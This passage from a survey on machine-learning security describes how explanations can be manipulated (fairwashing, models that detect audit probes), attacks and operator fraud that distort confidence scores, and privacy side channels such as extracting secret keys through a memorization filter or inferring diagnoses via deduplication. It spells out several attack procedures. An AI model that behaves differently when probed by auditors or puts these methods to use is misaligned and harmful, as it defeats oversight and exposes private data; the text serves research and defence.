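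Their argument has two steps, the first of which is the claim that a complicated model has no uniquely correct explanation. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals measure different things, and nothing in the model determines which gives the "true" reason. The lender can therefore choose the explainer, its settings, the reference data and even the model. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even when the predictions were the same.

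A lender can hide a model's use of sex by choosing the reference data for its Shapley values. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average in the reference data. Suppose being a woman (coded 1, with men coded 0) lowers an applicant's score by 0.2. If half the people in the reference data are women, sex gets a Shapley value of −0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.1 for a female applicant. If all of them are women, the value is −0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0. The lender could say that it was only comparing women with other women, and every number in the explanation would be correct.

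An examiner who wants to check whether the explanations match the model must be able to query it. But then she can test the model for discrimination directly, without the explanations. In the lending example, she could resubmit the woman's application as a man's, changing nothing else. The two income figures would still match, and the model would approve the application. Access to the source code and training data would let her rule out crude tampering, but she still could not show that the lender should have chosen a different explainer or reference group.

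This argument is convincing for audits of discrimination, although Bordt and colleagues admit that researchers still need to find out which legal requirements an examiner can check through queries alone. It is less convincing for applicants, who usually cannot query the model. A counterfactual can be useful to them even if the lender picked it from a hundred others. If a bank tells a woman that it would approve her with debts of 9,000 euros, she can pay off some debt, apply again and see whether the bank keeps its word. But she cannot learn from the counterfactual whether a man would have had to pay off anything.

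### Repaired explainers and direct tests

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that auditors could run the explainers themselves and use ones that are harder to fool. More realistic probes would help against the attack by Slack and colleagues, which depends on detecting the probes. When the detector was poor, both LIME and SHAP still ranked race first. LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, passed 0.8. The attack began to affect SHAP at about 0.45, but it needed a very accurate detector to hide the bias from SHAP completely. Realistic probes would not stop a lender from choosing a convenient reference group, but an auditor who runs the explainer can choose the group herself.

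An auditor can also look for signs that a model treats probes differently from real records. CAD-Detect, a test proposed by Carmichael and Scheirer in 2023, checks how well the model's decision on each record fits its decisions on similar real records, and flags the model if the fit is much worse for probes. In the lending example, the model approves a probe of a woman with debts of 8,500 euros, although it has declined every real woman like her. A companion method, CAD-Defend, discards such probes before computing the explanation. But *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) reports that a model can hide its reliance on chosen features without setting off CAD-Detect, so passing the test does not rule out a misleading explanation.

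Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) built an explainer, *Rule of Thumb*, that uses only decisions the model has already made on real records, so it needs no probes. It learns to predict those decisions from randomly chosen subsets of the features, then scores each feature value by how much knowing it should change the prediction. They repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues in ten experiments. In nine, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of cases. In the tenth, they ranked a decoy first more often than the sensitive feature. Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in all cases in six of them.

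These attacks targeted LIME and SHAP, so they do not show how well Rule of Thumb would work against an owner who expects it. Such an owner would have fewer ways to cheat, though, because he would have to change real decisions or falsify the records of them.

A bigger concern is that Rule of Thumb measures what predicts a decision, which may differ from what the model uses. If a lender looks only at working hours, and women in its data mostly work part-time, sex will help predict its decisions and may get a high score. Ferry and colleagues note that other explainers can also make a fair model look discriminatory. Auditors should therefore not rely on an explanation alone to decide whether a lender discriminates.

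Auditors who cannot query a model often train an imitation on its published decisions and explain that instead. Journalists at The Markup did this with Amazon's product recommendations, and Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit. Five imitations predicted the recommendations with similar accuracy, from 69% to 72%. SHAP ranked Amazon's own brands as the most important factor for all five, but the ranking of the other factors depended on the imitation. A company could mislead its auditors by presenting an equally accurate imitation with a more flattering explanation, much as a fairwashing lender would.

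*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the decisions are published, if auditors still rely on explanations to interpret them. Auditors do better to examine the decisions themselves. A model like the one in the lending example can hide its bias from probes, but it can't discriminate without treating real women differently from real men. Comparing approval rates would reveal the difference, and comparing men and women with similar incomes and debts would help rule out innocent causes.

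Resubmitting an application with only the sex changed is a more direct test, but the altered application may be implausible. If the form mentions maternity leave, it now describes a man on maternity leave, and the model may classify it as a test. The auditor would have to change the related answers as well, or find a real man whose application is otherwise similar.

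## Uncertainty estimates distorted by attackers and by operators

A system that abstains when its confidence is low needs reliable confidence scores. These scores can leak a model's weights, and they can also be distorted. An outside attacker can raise the system's confidence in wrong answers and lower it in correct ones, and a dishonest operator can artificially lower the scores for certain people to avoid serving them.

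Two figures measure how well abstention works. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, give the example of an image classifier that is wrong about 5% of the time if it answers every case. If it answers only the 80% of cases in which it is most confident, the risk falls to about 0.5%.

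### Pushing wrong answers up the ranking

The attack on confidence estimation (ACE) makes small changes to a model's inputs. These lower the model's confidence in correct predictions by moving them towards the decision boundary, and raise its confidence in wrong predictions by moving them away from it. No prediction crosses the boundary, so accuracy stays the same.

Suppose a lender's model predicts whether ten applicants will repay, and the lender accepts the six predictions with the highest confidence:

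| Case | Prediction | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| B | right | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| C | right | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D | right | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| E | right | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| F | right | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| G | right | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| H | right | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| I | wrong | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| J | wrong | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Before the attack, the lender accepts the predictions for A to F, and all six are right. Afterwards it accepts those for I, A, J, B, C and D, and two of the six, I and J, are wrong. The model was right about all four cases that the lender now passes to a loan officer. Its accuracy over all ten cases is 80% before and after the attack.

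The attack does different damage if the lender uses a fixed threshold instead of a fixed share. With a threshold of 0.82, the lender would accept six predictions before the attack and none after it, so the loan officers would have to handle every case.

To carry out the attack on an image x, the attacker works out for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the confidence κ. He then changes every pixel by the same small amount ε:

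x̃ = x − ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if the prediction is right, and

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if it is wrong.

If the perturbation changes the predicted label, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times in the experiments. If the label still changes, the attacker leaves the image unmodified. An attacker who cannot see the model's internals computes the perturbation directions on similar models and queries the target only for its labels.

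Galil and El-Yaniv tested this black-box version on five classifiers and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacker used ten models of the ResNet50 type to compute the changes. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the table shows the risk averaged over all levels of coverage:

| Model | Accuracy | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
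|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 14.2% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 6.7% | 8.1% | 21.0% | 36.0% |
| VGG16 | 73.5% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 20.8% | 29.8% |

If confidence scores were random, the average risk would equal the model's overall error rate, which is 24% for ResNet50 and 22% for EfficientNetB0. At ε = 0.05, the average risk of all five models exceeded their error rates, so a user would have done better choosing cases at random. At ε = 0.005, this was true only of ResNet50, probably because the attacker's models were of the same type.

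The smallest changes may be hard to use in practice. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels per colour, so a change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of the step between levels, and saving the image would usually erase it. A change of 0.005 is a little more than one step.

An attacker who knows the model's weights can do more harm with the same changes. At ε = 0.005, almost all of EfficientNetB0's 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The model misclassifies about 22% of the images, so the attack moved nearly all of these mistakes to the top of the confidence ranking.

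The attacker does not need to know how the service measures confidence. SelectiveNet, for example, is a network with a separate output trained to decide which cases to reject. One version was wrong on 0.67% of the cases it accepted. An attack that targeted the rejection output directly raised this to 7.7%, and one that targeted the ordinary confidence score instead raised it to 8.3%.

The attacker needs to know which predictions are wrong, perhaps by using a more accurate model, unless he doesn't care whether they are. Galil and El-Yaniv imagine someone who wants to bankrupt a lender and so raises the model's confidence in every approval and lowers it in every refusal.

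"Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy" argues that a lender would not notice its attack, ACE, by monitoring its model's accuracy. This holds only if the lender measures accuracy over all applications. In practice, the lender learns only whether the people it lends to repay, and under ACE they would default more often than expected. The lender would therefore notice eventually, but only after losing money.

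### Attacks that ignore whether the model is right

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers who raise or lower a model's uncertainty, whether or not its predictions are correct. Raising it is an attack on availability, because if a hospital's model reports high uncertainty on every scan, doctors have to check them all. Lowering it is an attack on integrity. For example, if bad weather makes a model's crowd count far too low, police might trust the count because the attack has hidden the model's uncertainty.

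They tested only attacks that lower uncertainty. Their main targets were two methods that treat disagreement between predictions as a sign of uncertainty. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately and compares their outputs. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and compares the results.

An attacker can change the image to reduce this variation directly, but a simpler attack worked better. It pushes all the predictions towards the class that the model already ranks highest. This requires no correct labels and does not lower the model's accuracy.

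The attack also undermined the use of uncertainty to spot unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 600 CIFAR-10 test images mixed with 900 images of other things. Without an attack, the models were more uncertain about the unfamiliar images, so they could reject those first. When the researchers altered the unfamiliar images enough, the models rejected the familiar ones first.

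Ledda and colleagues found deep ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested, while Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than a single network. The two results may be compatible, because Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout rather than with a single ordinary network, and they used changes of up to 0.031. Ensembles seem to help mainly against very small changes. When Galil and El-Yaniv tested ε = 0.0005 with an attacker who knew all the weights, the average risk was 13% for an ensemble of ten networks and 27% for a single network. With ε = 0.005, it was 51% and 56%.

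Lowering uncertainty is harder in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image, for example as "tumour" or "healthy tissue". Models are usually unsure along the edges of objects because the label changes abruptly there. In the experiments, the attack that reduces variation left much of this uncertainty in place. Ledda and colleagues therefore pushed every pixel towards the most common label, usually "background". This removed the boundaries between labels, and uncertainty fell across the whole image.

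Unlike ACE, this attack also changes the predictions, because the object disappears from the map. In a hospital, the model could miss a tumour on a scan and indicate no uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues illustrate the attack with two photographs of everyday scenes, which show that it is possible but not how often it succeeds.

### Four ways to spoil calibration

A score can rank cases correctly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if a model that is right 90% of the time always reports a confidence of about 50%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

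ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested four attacks that increase this error without changing any predicted label. One lowers all confidence scores, and another raises them all. A third, the maximum miscalibration attack, lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, as ACE does. The fourth gives each prediction a random target confidence, so the scores look more natural but mean very little.

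For the maximum miscalibration attack, they proved a limit. Suppose a model chooses among K classes and is right on a share q of cases. The lowest confidence it can have in a predicted class is 1/K, so correct predictions can add at most q(1 − 1/K) to the error. Wrong predictions with 100% confidence can add 1 − q. The total is

q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K.

For a model with 100 classes and 88% accuracy, this is about 99%. The real attacks stopped after a limited number of attempts and did not get that far. These are the results for a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-100, when the attacker could see only the model's outputs:

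| Attack | Calibration error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 92% |
| Lower all scores | 54.0% | 47% |
| Raise all scores | 12.4% | nearly 100% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 60.6% | 50% |
| Random confidence | 55.8% | 51% |

Raising all the scores did little harm because the model was usually right. On Caltech-101, another set of photographs, this attack even reduced the model's calibration error from 3.5% to 2.8%, because its scores had been slightly too low.

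Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For images on which the ResNet classifier was about 90% confident, lowering confidence by ten percentage points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it by the same amount took 36.5. For a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, the figures were 20 and 884. Attackers may therefore find it easier to flood a service's human reviewers with cases than to make the service overconfident.

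Existing detectors of manipulated images often missed attacks that only lowered the model's confidence. One detector distinguished clean images from ordinary adversarial ones, which change the prediction, with an area under the curve of 90%. For the confidence-lowering attacks, its score fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. On traffic signs, however, detectors still caught most attacks by people who knew the model's weights.

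An attacker can also distort a model's uncertainty estimates during training. Obadinma and colleagues describe work by Zeng and others, who added manipulated examples to the training data so that the model became highly confident about chosen unfamiliar inputs. The attacker does not have to alter those inputs later.

### Repairing the scores or training a tougher model

Obadinma and colleagues tested a range of defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are some of the results for the same type of classifier on CIFAR-100:

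| Defence | Accuracy | Error before attack | Error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 5.2% | 60.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 88% | 3.4% | 64.3% |
| Adversarial training | 79% | 3.5% | 43.1% |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84% | 4.8% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 88% | 3.8% | 22.5% |
| Compression scaling | 88% | 5.1% | 21.8% |

Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all the model's logits by one constant, which developers choose using clean data. It did not help here because the attack raises some scores and lowers others.

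Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed to counter these attacks, moves low confidence scores into a higher and narrower range. It relies on the model usually being right, so that a low score is more likely to come from an attack than from real doubt. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but it moves whole bins of scores upwards together, so it probably leaves the ranking mostly unchanged. In the lending example, the wrong predictions for I and J would still be near the top. A system that abstains on its least confident cases would gain little from the lower calibration error.

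Adversarial training includes manipulated images in the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave no significant protection against ACE, although their black-box test showed some benefit at ε = 0.005, where the average risk was 12.7% with adversarial training and 18.5% without it. At ε = 0.05, there was almost no difference.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, studied 23 models from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist manipulated inputs. They argue that such models also resist attacks on their uncertainty estimates, partly because their predictions are less confident to begin with.

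Their theory covers a choice between two classes. Suppose that a share z of the cases that look like x belong to class A. Ordinary training, with enough data, leads the model to report the probability α = z. In adversarial training, an attacker can shift the reported probability by an amount β in whichever direction hurts the model. The training loss is then

−z · log(α − β) − (1 − z) · log(1 − α − β).

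Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best response:

α = z − β(2z − 1).

If 90% of such cases belong to class A and β is 0.1, the model outputs a confidence of 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.82 instead of 0.90. An attacker must therefore raise the confidence by more to make the model overconfident. Making the model as uncertain as possible requires pushing its prediction to the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes difficult.

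In the experiments, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident before any attack. After an attack that raised their confidence, nine were overconfident. The protection varied widely among the six models tested on images from unfamiliar classes. Most could still distinguish these images from familiar ones after the attack, though less reliably, but one became more confident about the unfamiliar images than about the familiar ones.

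An uncertainty score can be stable under attack without being useful. On CIFAR-10, the model with the second-smallest range of uncertainty under attack had an average confidence 39 percentage points below its accuracy, even without an attack. It was hard to manipulate partly because its confidence was low on almost every input. Ledda and colleagues marked the result for the model with the smallest range as unreliable, because its rank may be due to a technical quirk that makes its gradients misleading.

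### Sets of answers instead of scores

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty without relying on calibrated scores. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A large set indicates that the case is difficult.

Suppose a hospital has a model that gives a probability to each possible diagnosis of a skin lesion. To build prediction sets, the hospital takes 99 earlier patients with known diagnoses and notes the probability the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, say 0.40. A new patient's set contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.40.

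If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her case is equally likely to have any place in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the top 90, in which case the set contains her true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces larger sets.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. An attack breaks this condition. Suppose the model gives 0.50 to a harmless mole and 0.42 to melanoma, a form of skin cancer, and the set contains both. If an attacker alters the photograph so that melanoma's probability falls to 0.34, the set no longer includes it. The model's first choice stays the same, but the doctor no longer sees a warning. Someone who can tamper with the records of the 99 earlier patients could move the threshold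 for every new patient.

A robust version allows for the attack in advance. If the hospital knows that an attacker can change any probability by at most 0.10, it can lower the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30. Any true diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.40 on the original photograph still has at least 0.30 on the altered one, so the 90% guarantee still holds.

The sets are larger because the threshold is lower for every patient, including those whose photographs nobody has altered. Probabilities add up to one, so at most two diagnoses can reach a threshold of 0.40, but three can reach 0.30 and five can reach 0.20. If the attacker could change a probability by 0.40, the threshold would have to fall to zero, and every set would contain every diagnosis.

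The hospital therefore needs a tight and reliable bound on what an attacker can do. Averaging the model's predictions over many noisy copies of the input can provide a bound, because it limits how far a small alteration can move the result. Obadinma and colleagues tested such guarantees for confidence scores. The guaranteed minimum confidence was about the same for attacked and original images, but they point out that these methods are slow and reduce accuracy.

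The 90% is also an average over all patients. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of men and 70% of women, and a fifth of the patients are women, the overall figure is 90%.

Conformal prediction can also use the confidence that a language model states in words, such as "I am 80% sure", as long as the hospital treats the earlier cases the same way. But the model generates this statement as text, and the stated figure may not match the model's internal probabilities. Anyone who can add text to the prompt, for example in a document the model reads, may be able to influence the stated confidence without computing a gradient.

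### A lender that fakes doubt

A system's operator can also distort its uncertainty estimates. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but would attract a regulator's attention if it rejected them, so it makes its model report low confidence on them instead. The model then abstains, and the lender sends these applicants to a long review with demanding requirements. Many give up, and the lender's records show few rejections.

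The lender does this with a training method that Rabanser and colleagues call Mirage. For most applicants, it trains the model in the usual way. For the chosen group, it trains the model to give the correct outcome a probability of only

m + (1 − m)/C,

and each of the other outcomes (1 − m)/C, where C is the number of possible outcomes and m is a small margin. With two outcomes and m = 0.2, the model gives 0.6 to the correct outcome and 0.4 to the other. If the lender refers every application with a confidence below 0.65 to a reviewer, it refers the whole group.

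Because the model still rates the correct outcome as slightly more likely, an auditor who checks only accuracy sees nothing wrong. The lender also keeps useful predictions about these applicants, so it can still pick out the ones it wants. It can define the group by a feature, such as occupation, or by supplying examples.

Rabanser and colleagues also prove that a lender could do this without retraining. The lender can add units to a trained network that detect inputs in a chosen range and add a constant to their logits, leaving the outputs for all other inputs unchanged. In practice this becomes cumbersome if the lender wants fine control over the scores, so the researchers developed Mirage.

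Unlike most of the manipulated explanations in the previous section, this fraud changes what happens to real applicants, so an auditor could compare how often the lender refers people from different groups. But the lender can justify referring one group more often by saying that its model has less information about that group, so caution is appropriate. The auditor then has to find out whether the model's uncertainty about the group is real.

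### Checking calibration without seeing the model

A calibration plot can show whether the model's doubt is real. It has confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one, so the points of a well-calibrated model lie on the diagonal. If the lender's model has a confidence of 0.60 for 200 people in the group and the doubt is real, about 120 of the predictions should be right. If about 180 are right, the point is at 90% instead of 60%, far above the diagonal, and the model's confidence scores for these people are too low.

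The auditor needs the model's true outputs to draw the plot. The lender may refuse to hand over the model because it is a trade secret, and if the lender reports only the scores, it can make them up. Confidential Guardian, a system designed by Rabanser and colleagues, addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that hidden information has a certain property without revealing anything else about it.

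The check works roughly as follows:

1. The lender fixes its model's weights with a cryptographic code that keeps them secret but prevents it from swapping them unnoticed.
2. The auditor supplies reference records with known outcomes.
3. The lender runs the model on these records and proves that the outputs come from the fixed weights.
4. The proof also covers the calculation of the calibration error, and shows whether it is below a publicly known limit.

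The auditor learns whether the model passes but nothing about its weights. The lender must also prove that its customers' scores come from the same model, because otherwise it could show the auditor a model that passes and use one that would fail.

A proof that the lender ran its model correctly would not be enough without the calibration check, because a Mirage model reports artificially low confidence even when it runs correctly. In principle, the lender could instead prove that it trained the model honestly, but Rabanser and colleagues consider this infeasible with current methods for all but simple models.

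The check works only if the reference records include enough people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. Even if the records include them, averaging can hide the group's calibration error. Suppose the 200 people share a bin with 800 others about whom the model is genuinely unsure, and it is right on 480 of those. The bin's accuracy is then (180 + 480) / 1,000 = 66%, only six points above the confidence. If the auditor used 10,000 records and the rest are perfectly calibrated, the overall calibration error is 0.6%, which many honest models exceed. She should instead calculate the error separately for each group she is concerned about.

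The lender should not know the reference records in advance either, since it could train the model to be confident about exactly those people. The auditor also needs to know how each case turned out, which is a serious difficulty for loans because nobody knows whether an applicant would have repaid a loan she never received. Records from other lenders could supply the missing outcomes, but their customers may differ from the people this lender turned away.

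A lender can fail the check without committing fraud, since the adversarially trained models studied by Ledda and colleagues were also mostly underconfident, and a lender might use one for good reasons. The auditor would have to look at whether the underconfidence affects all applicants or mainly one group. Passing the check also doesn't rule out manipulation by outsiders. If someone alters an application to lower the model's confidence, as in the attacks by Obadinma and colleagues, the lender can still prove that its model computed the resulting score correctly.

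## Privacy filters that reveal the data they protect

Developers add some filters to protect private data. Such a filter has to compare text or images with that data, so an outsider who can observe the filter's effects may learn about the data. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on four kinds of component: filters on a model's output, code that prepares its input, filters that clean the training data, and filters that reject queries.

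"Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems" calls a leak a side channel only if an attacker learns significantly more than a similarly capable attacker could learn from the model alone. The attackers in the paper have only black-box access to the model, but they usually know which filters the service uses and how these work. This is plausible because many developers rely on the same few standard tools.

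### A filter that blocks training text

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and output them word for word. To prevent this, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has a filter that blocks output matching the training data. Such a filter can check each token before the service outputs it. If the token would complete a sequence of, say, 20 tokens that also occurs in the training data, the filter replaces it with the most likely token that would not.

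A service with this filter never outputs a 20-token sequence from its training data, so any 20-token sequence it does output was not in that data. An attacker who sees such an output can therefore rule out membership without error. Proving membership is harder, because when the service doesn't output a text, the filter may have blocked it or the model may have given it a low probability.

Some services, including Copilot, let users switch the filter off, which makes it easy to tell whether the filter blocked a continuation or the model didn't produce it. With the filter off, the attacker looks for a point in the text where the model continues it correctly, then sends the same prompt with the filter on. If the continuation changes, the filter has blocked it, so the text was in the training data.

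If the filter is always on, the attacker can write a prompt that makes the continuation almost certain. To test the sequence "A B C D", they send "A B C D A B C D A B C". Any capable language model will continue this pattern with D, so if the service outputs something else, the filter has almost certainly blocked D.

Most of this leak comes from the filter rather than the model. Du and colleagues report that, under rigorous tests, the usual membership inference attacks do no better than guessing on the large text collections used to pretrain language models. Developers typically use each text only once during pretraining, and a single text among so many has little influence on the model. Newer attacks do better by combining evidence from whole documents or training hundreds of shadow models, but an attacker who exploits the filter doesn't need to do either.

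Debenedetti and colleagues used Copilot's filter to estimate when GitHub had last collected training data. They sampled changes made at different times to tqdm, a popular open-source project, and checked whether Copilot would output the new code with the filter on. It did for every sampled change made after October 2021, so the collection probably ended then. The attack made several errors on older code, and the details of Copilot's filter are secret. But other OpenAI models had the same cutoff, which supports the estimate.

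### Recovering private keys from the filter

An attacker can also use a filter to recover text he has never seen, which can be more sensitive than the date on which GitHub collected public code. Suppose a training file contains "the PIN code 4 7 1 9", and the filter blocks any sequence of four tokens from the training data. The attacker knows only the first three words. He tests each digit from 0 to 9 as the next token, and only 4 triggers the filter. He then tests which digit follows "PIN code 4", and finds 7. Recovering the whole code this way takes at most 40 tests, although there are 10,000 possible codes. Vaudenay's attack on encryption was similarly efficient because the padding error let the attacker check one byte at a time.

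The researchers tried this on GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. They built a filter from all the 20-token sequences in the models' training data, then added 1,000 private keys of the kind used to log in to servers. They added the keys only to the filter, not to the training data, so the models could not have memorised them. The experiment simulates a company whose training data includes secret keys. The company's filter would contain all of the keys even if its model had memorised none of them.

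The attacker starts with the standard heading of a key file and tests possible next tokens. The tests were right more than 99.9% of the time, but a key can continue with over 10,000 different tokens, so an error rate of 0.1% would leave about ten wrong candidates at each step. The attacker follows the candidates one after another, starting with tokens common in such keys. A wrong candidate soon leads to a dead end, where the filter blocks none of the possible next tokens.

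| Model | Parameters | Keys recovered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 125 million | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1.3 billion | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 89.8% | 344,000 |

Model size made almost no difference, as expected if the keys come from the filter. At one query per second, 340,000 queries take about four days.

This does not show that any real service has leaked keys. The attack requires a filter that checks output against the whole training set, training data that contains keys, and an attacker who knows the text just before them. Copilot's filter was the only widely used one of this kind that the researchers knew of.

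### Usernames in a tokenizer

Code that prepares a model's input can also leak data. A language model's tokenizer divides text into tokens, and developers usually build its vocabulary from strings that appear often in a collection of text. The vocabulary can therefore reveal what the collection contained. GPT-2's vocabulary includes the names of individual Reddit users, such as "TheNitromeFan". This is more worrying if the text is private, such as medical records.

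Some companies keep their vocabularies secret, but an attacker can find out whether a string is a single token by testing how much of the model's input it fills. Suppose a model can process 1,000 tokens at once. The attacker writes "My favorite color is red", repeats the string 750 times, and ends with "My favorite color is". If the string is one token, the repetitions fill 750 tokens, and the model can still use the first sentence to answer "red". If the string is two tokens, the repetitions fill 1,500, so the service cuts off the first sentence and the model no longer has the color.

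Recovering GPT-2's whole vocabulary this way took about 820 million queries, which would be too many for most attackers. Working out how the tokenizer divides a particular text takes far fewer, roughly 30,000 queries per megabyte.

### Deleting duplicates from the training data

Models are much more likely to memorise text or images that occur many times in their training data, so developers often delete duplicates before training. This usually improves privacy, but it also means that one person's record can determine whether another record stays in the training set.

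Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular photograph of a dog is in the data a developer uses to build a classifier. Before the developer collects the data, the attacker plants a copy of the photograph mislabelled "truck". If the original is also in the data, the developer's deduplication tool deletes both. Otherwise the copy stays, and the model learns to label the photograph as a truck. The attacker later submits the photograph to the model. If the model gives "truck" a low probability, the original was probably in the data. A mislabelled copy is easier to detect than an ordinary training example because models usually memorise the mislabelled pictures they train on.

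Some tools keep one copy instead of deleting every copy. The mislabelled copy survives about half the time even when the original is in the data, so this attack misses more than half of the members. But if the tool also looks for near-copies, the attacker can plant several altered versions of the photograph, each similar to the original but not to the others.

The tool in the experiments turns each image into a list of numbers with length one. It multiplies two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and treats the images as duplicates if the result is at least 0.9. If the original's list is (1, 0, 0, …), the attacker can aim for altered images with these lists:

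(0.9, 0.44, 0, …) and (0.9, 0, 0.44, …).

Each altered image has a similarity of 0.9 to the original, but the altered images have a similarity of only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to each other, so the tool keeps them all if the original is absent. If the original is present, the tool links them through it into one group and deletes all but one image. The attacker tests all the altered images together, so the one image left hardly affects the result.

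The researchers tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 with 250 target images. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The standard attack is the likelihood ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues, which does not involve planting any data.

| What the developer deletes | Standard attack | New attack | Images planted per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies | 2.7% | 98.0% | 1 |
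| All exact copies but one | 2.7% | 40.9% | 1 |
| All near-copies but one | 2.9% | 90.4% | 8 |

Deduplication caused most of the leak, though planting images could account for part of the difference. Truth Serum, an earlier attack that also plants a mislabelled copy, found only 4.0% of members when the developer deleted nothing, but 79.3% when the developer deleted all copies.

The attacker does not need to know exactly how the tool works. Planting one exact copy is the best choice for three of the four methods the researchers considered, and it still works for the fourth. The attack with altered images requires a good guess at the tool's similarity threshold, but most of the images still worked when the guess was off by 2%, so varying the threshold at random would give little protection.

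In these attacks, the attacker already has the image and learns only whether it was in the data. With text, he could learn a fact that he doesn't know. Tools for text often delete any sequence of a certain length that occurs more than once. Suppose the length is three words, and the attacker knows that the training data includes a medical form with the sentence "patient has … since May". To test for diabetes, he plants three strings:

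- copper patient has diabetes violin
- copper has diabetes since violin
- copper diabetes since May violin

The attacker plants similar strings for other illnesses, with a different pair of odd words for each illness. If the form says "diabetes", the tool deletes the middle of all three diabetes strings, because those words also occur in the form, and leaves "copper violin" three times. If the form names another illness, the diabetes strings stay intact. After training, the attacker checks which pair of odd words the model has the lowest loss on. That pair probably belongs to the illness named in the form.

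Filters against poisoning, the planting of harmful training data, can leak in a similar way. In federated learning, participants train a model together by sending in updates instead of their data. A filter called FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants whose updates are too similar, since one attacker may control them all. To test whether a certain person is taking part, an attacker can join with photographs of that person. If she is, the filter reduces the influence of both, and the model's performance on the attacker's photographs fails to improve. In a test with five participants, this attack was right 85% of the time. Without using the filter's effect, even an unrealistically well-informed attacker was right only 67.5% of the time.

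### When the privacy guarantee does not cover the filter

Differentially private training does not prevent these attacks if its proof covers only the training step. For example, the output filter, which blocks a text if the training data contains it, can still reveal that data because adding noise during training does not change what the filter contains.

Deduplication undermines the guarantee of differential privacy, which applies to datasets that differ in one record. Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 near-copies of one image to a dataset, then made a second dataset by removing only the original image. The two datasets differed in one record before deduplication and in 256 afterwards.

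If replacing or removing one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of e^ε, then doing so 256 times can change it by a factor of up to

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(256ε).

With ε = 1, this number has 112 digits. The proof is still correct for the data that reached the training step, but it guarantees practically nothing for the data the developer collected.

The researchers trained 128 models with differential privacy after deduplication. From their attack's success, they estimated how large the privacy budget of the whole system must be, with δ = 0.00001:

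| Stated ε | Actual ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | at least 17 |
| 3 | at least 22 |

With a budget of 7.5, the guarantee no longer rules out that an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% finds nearly every member.

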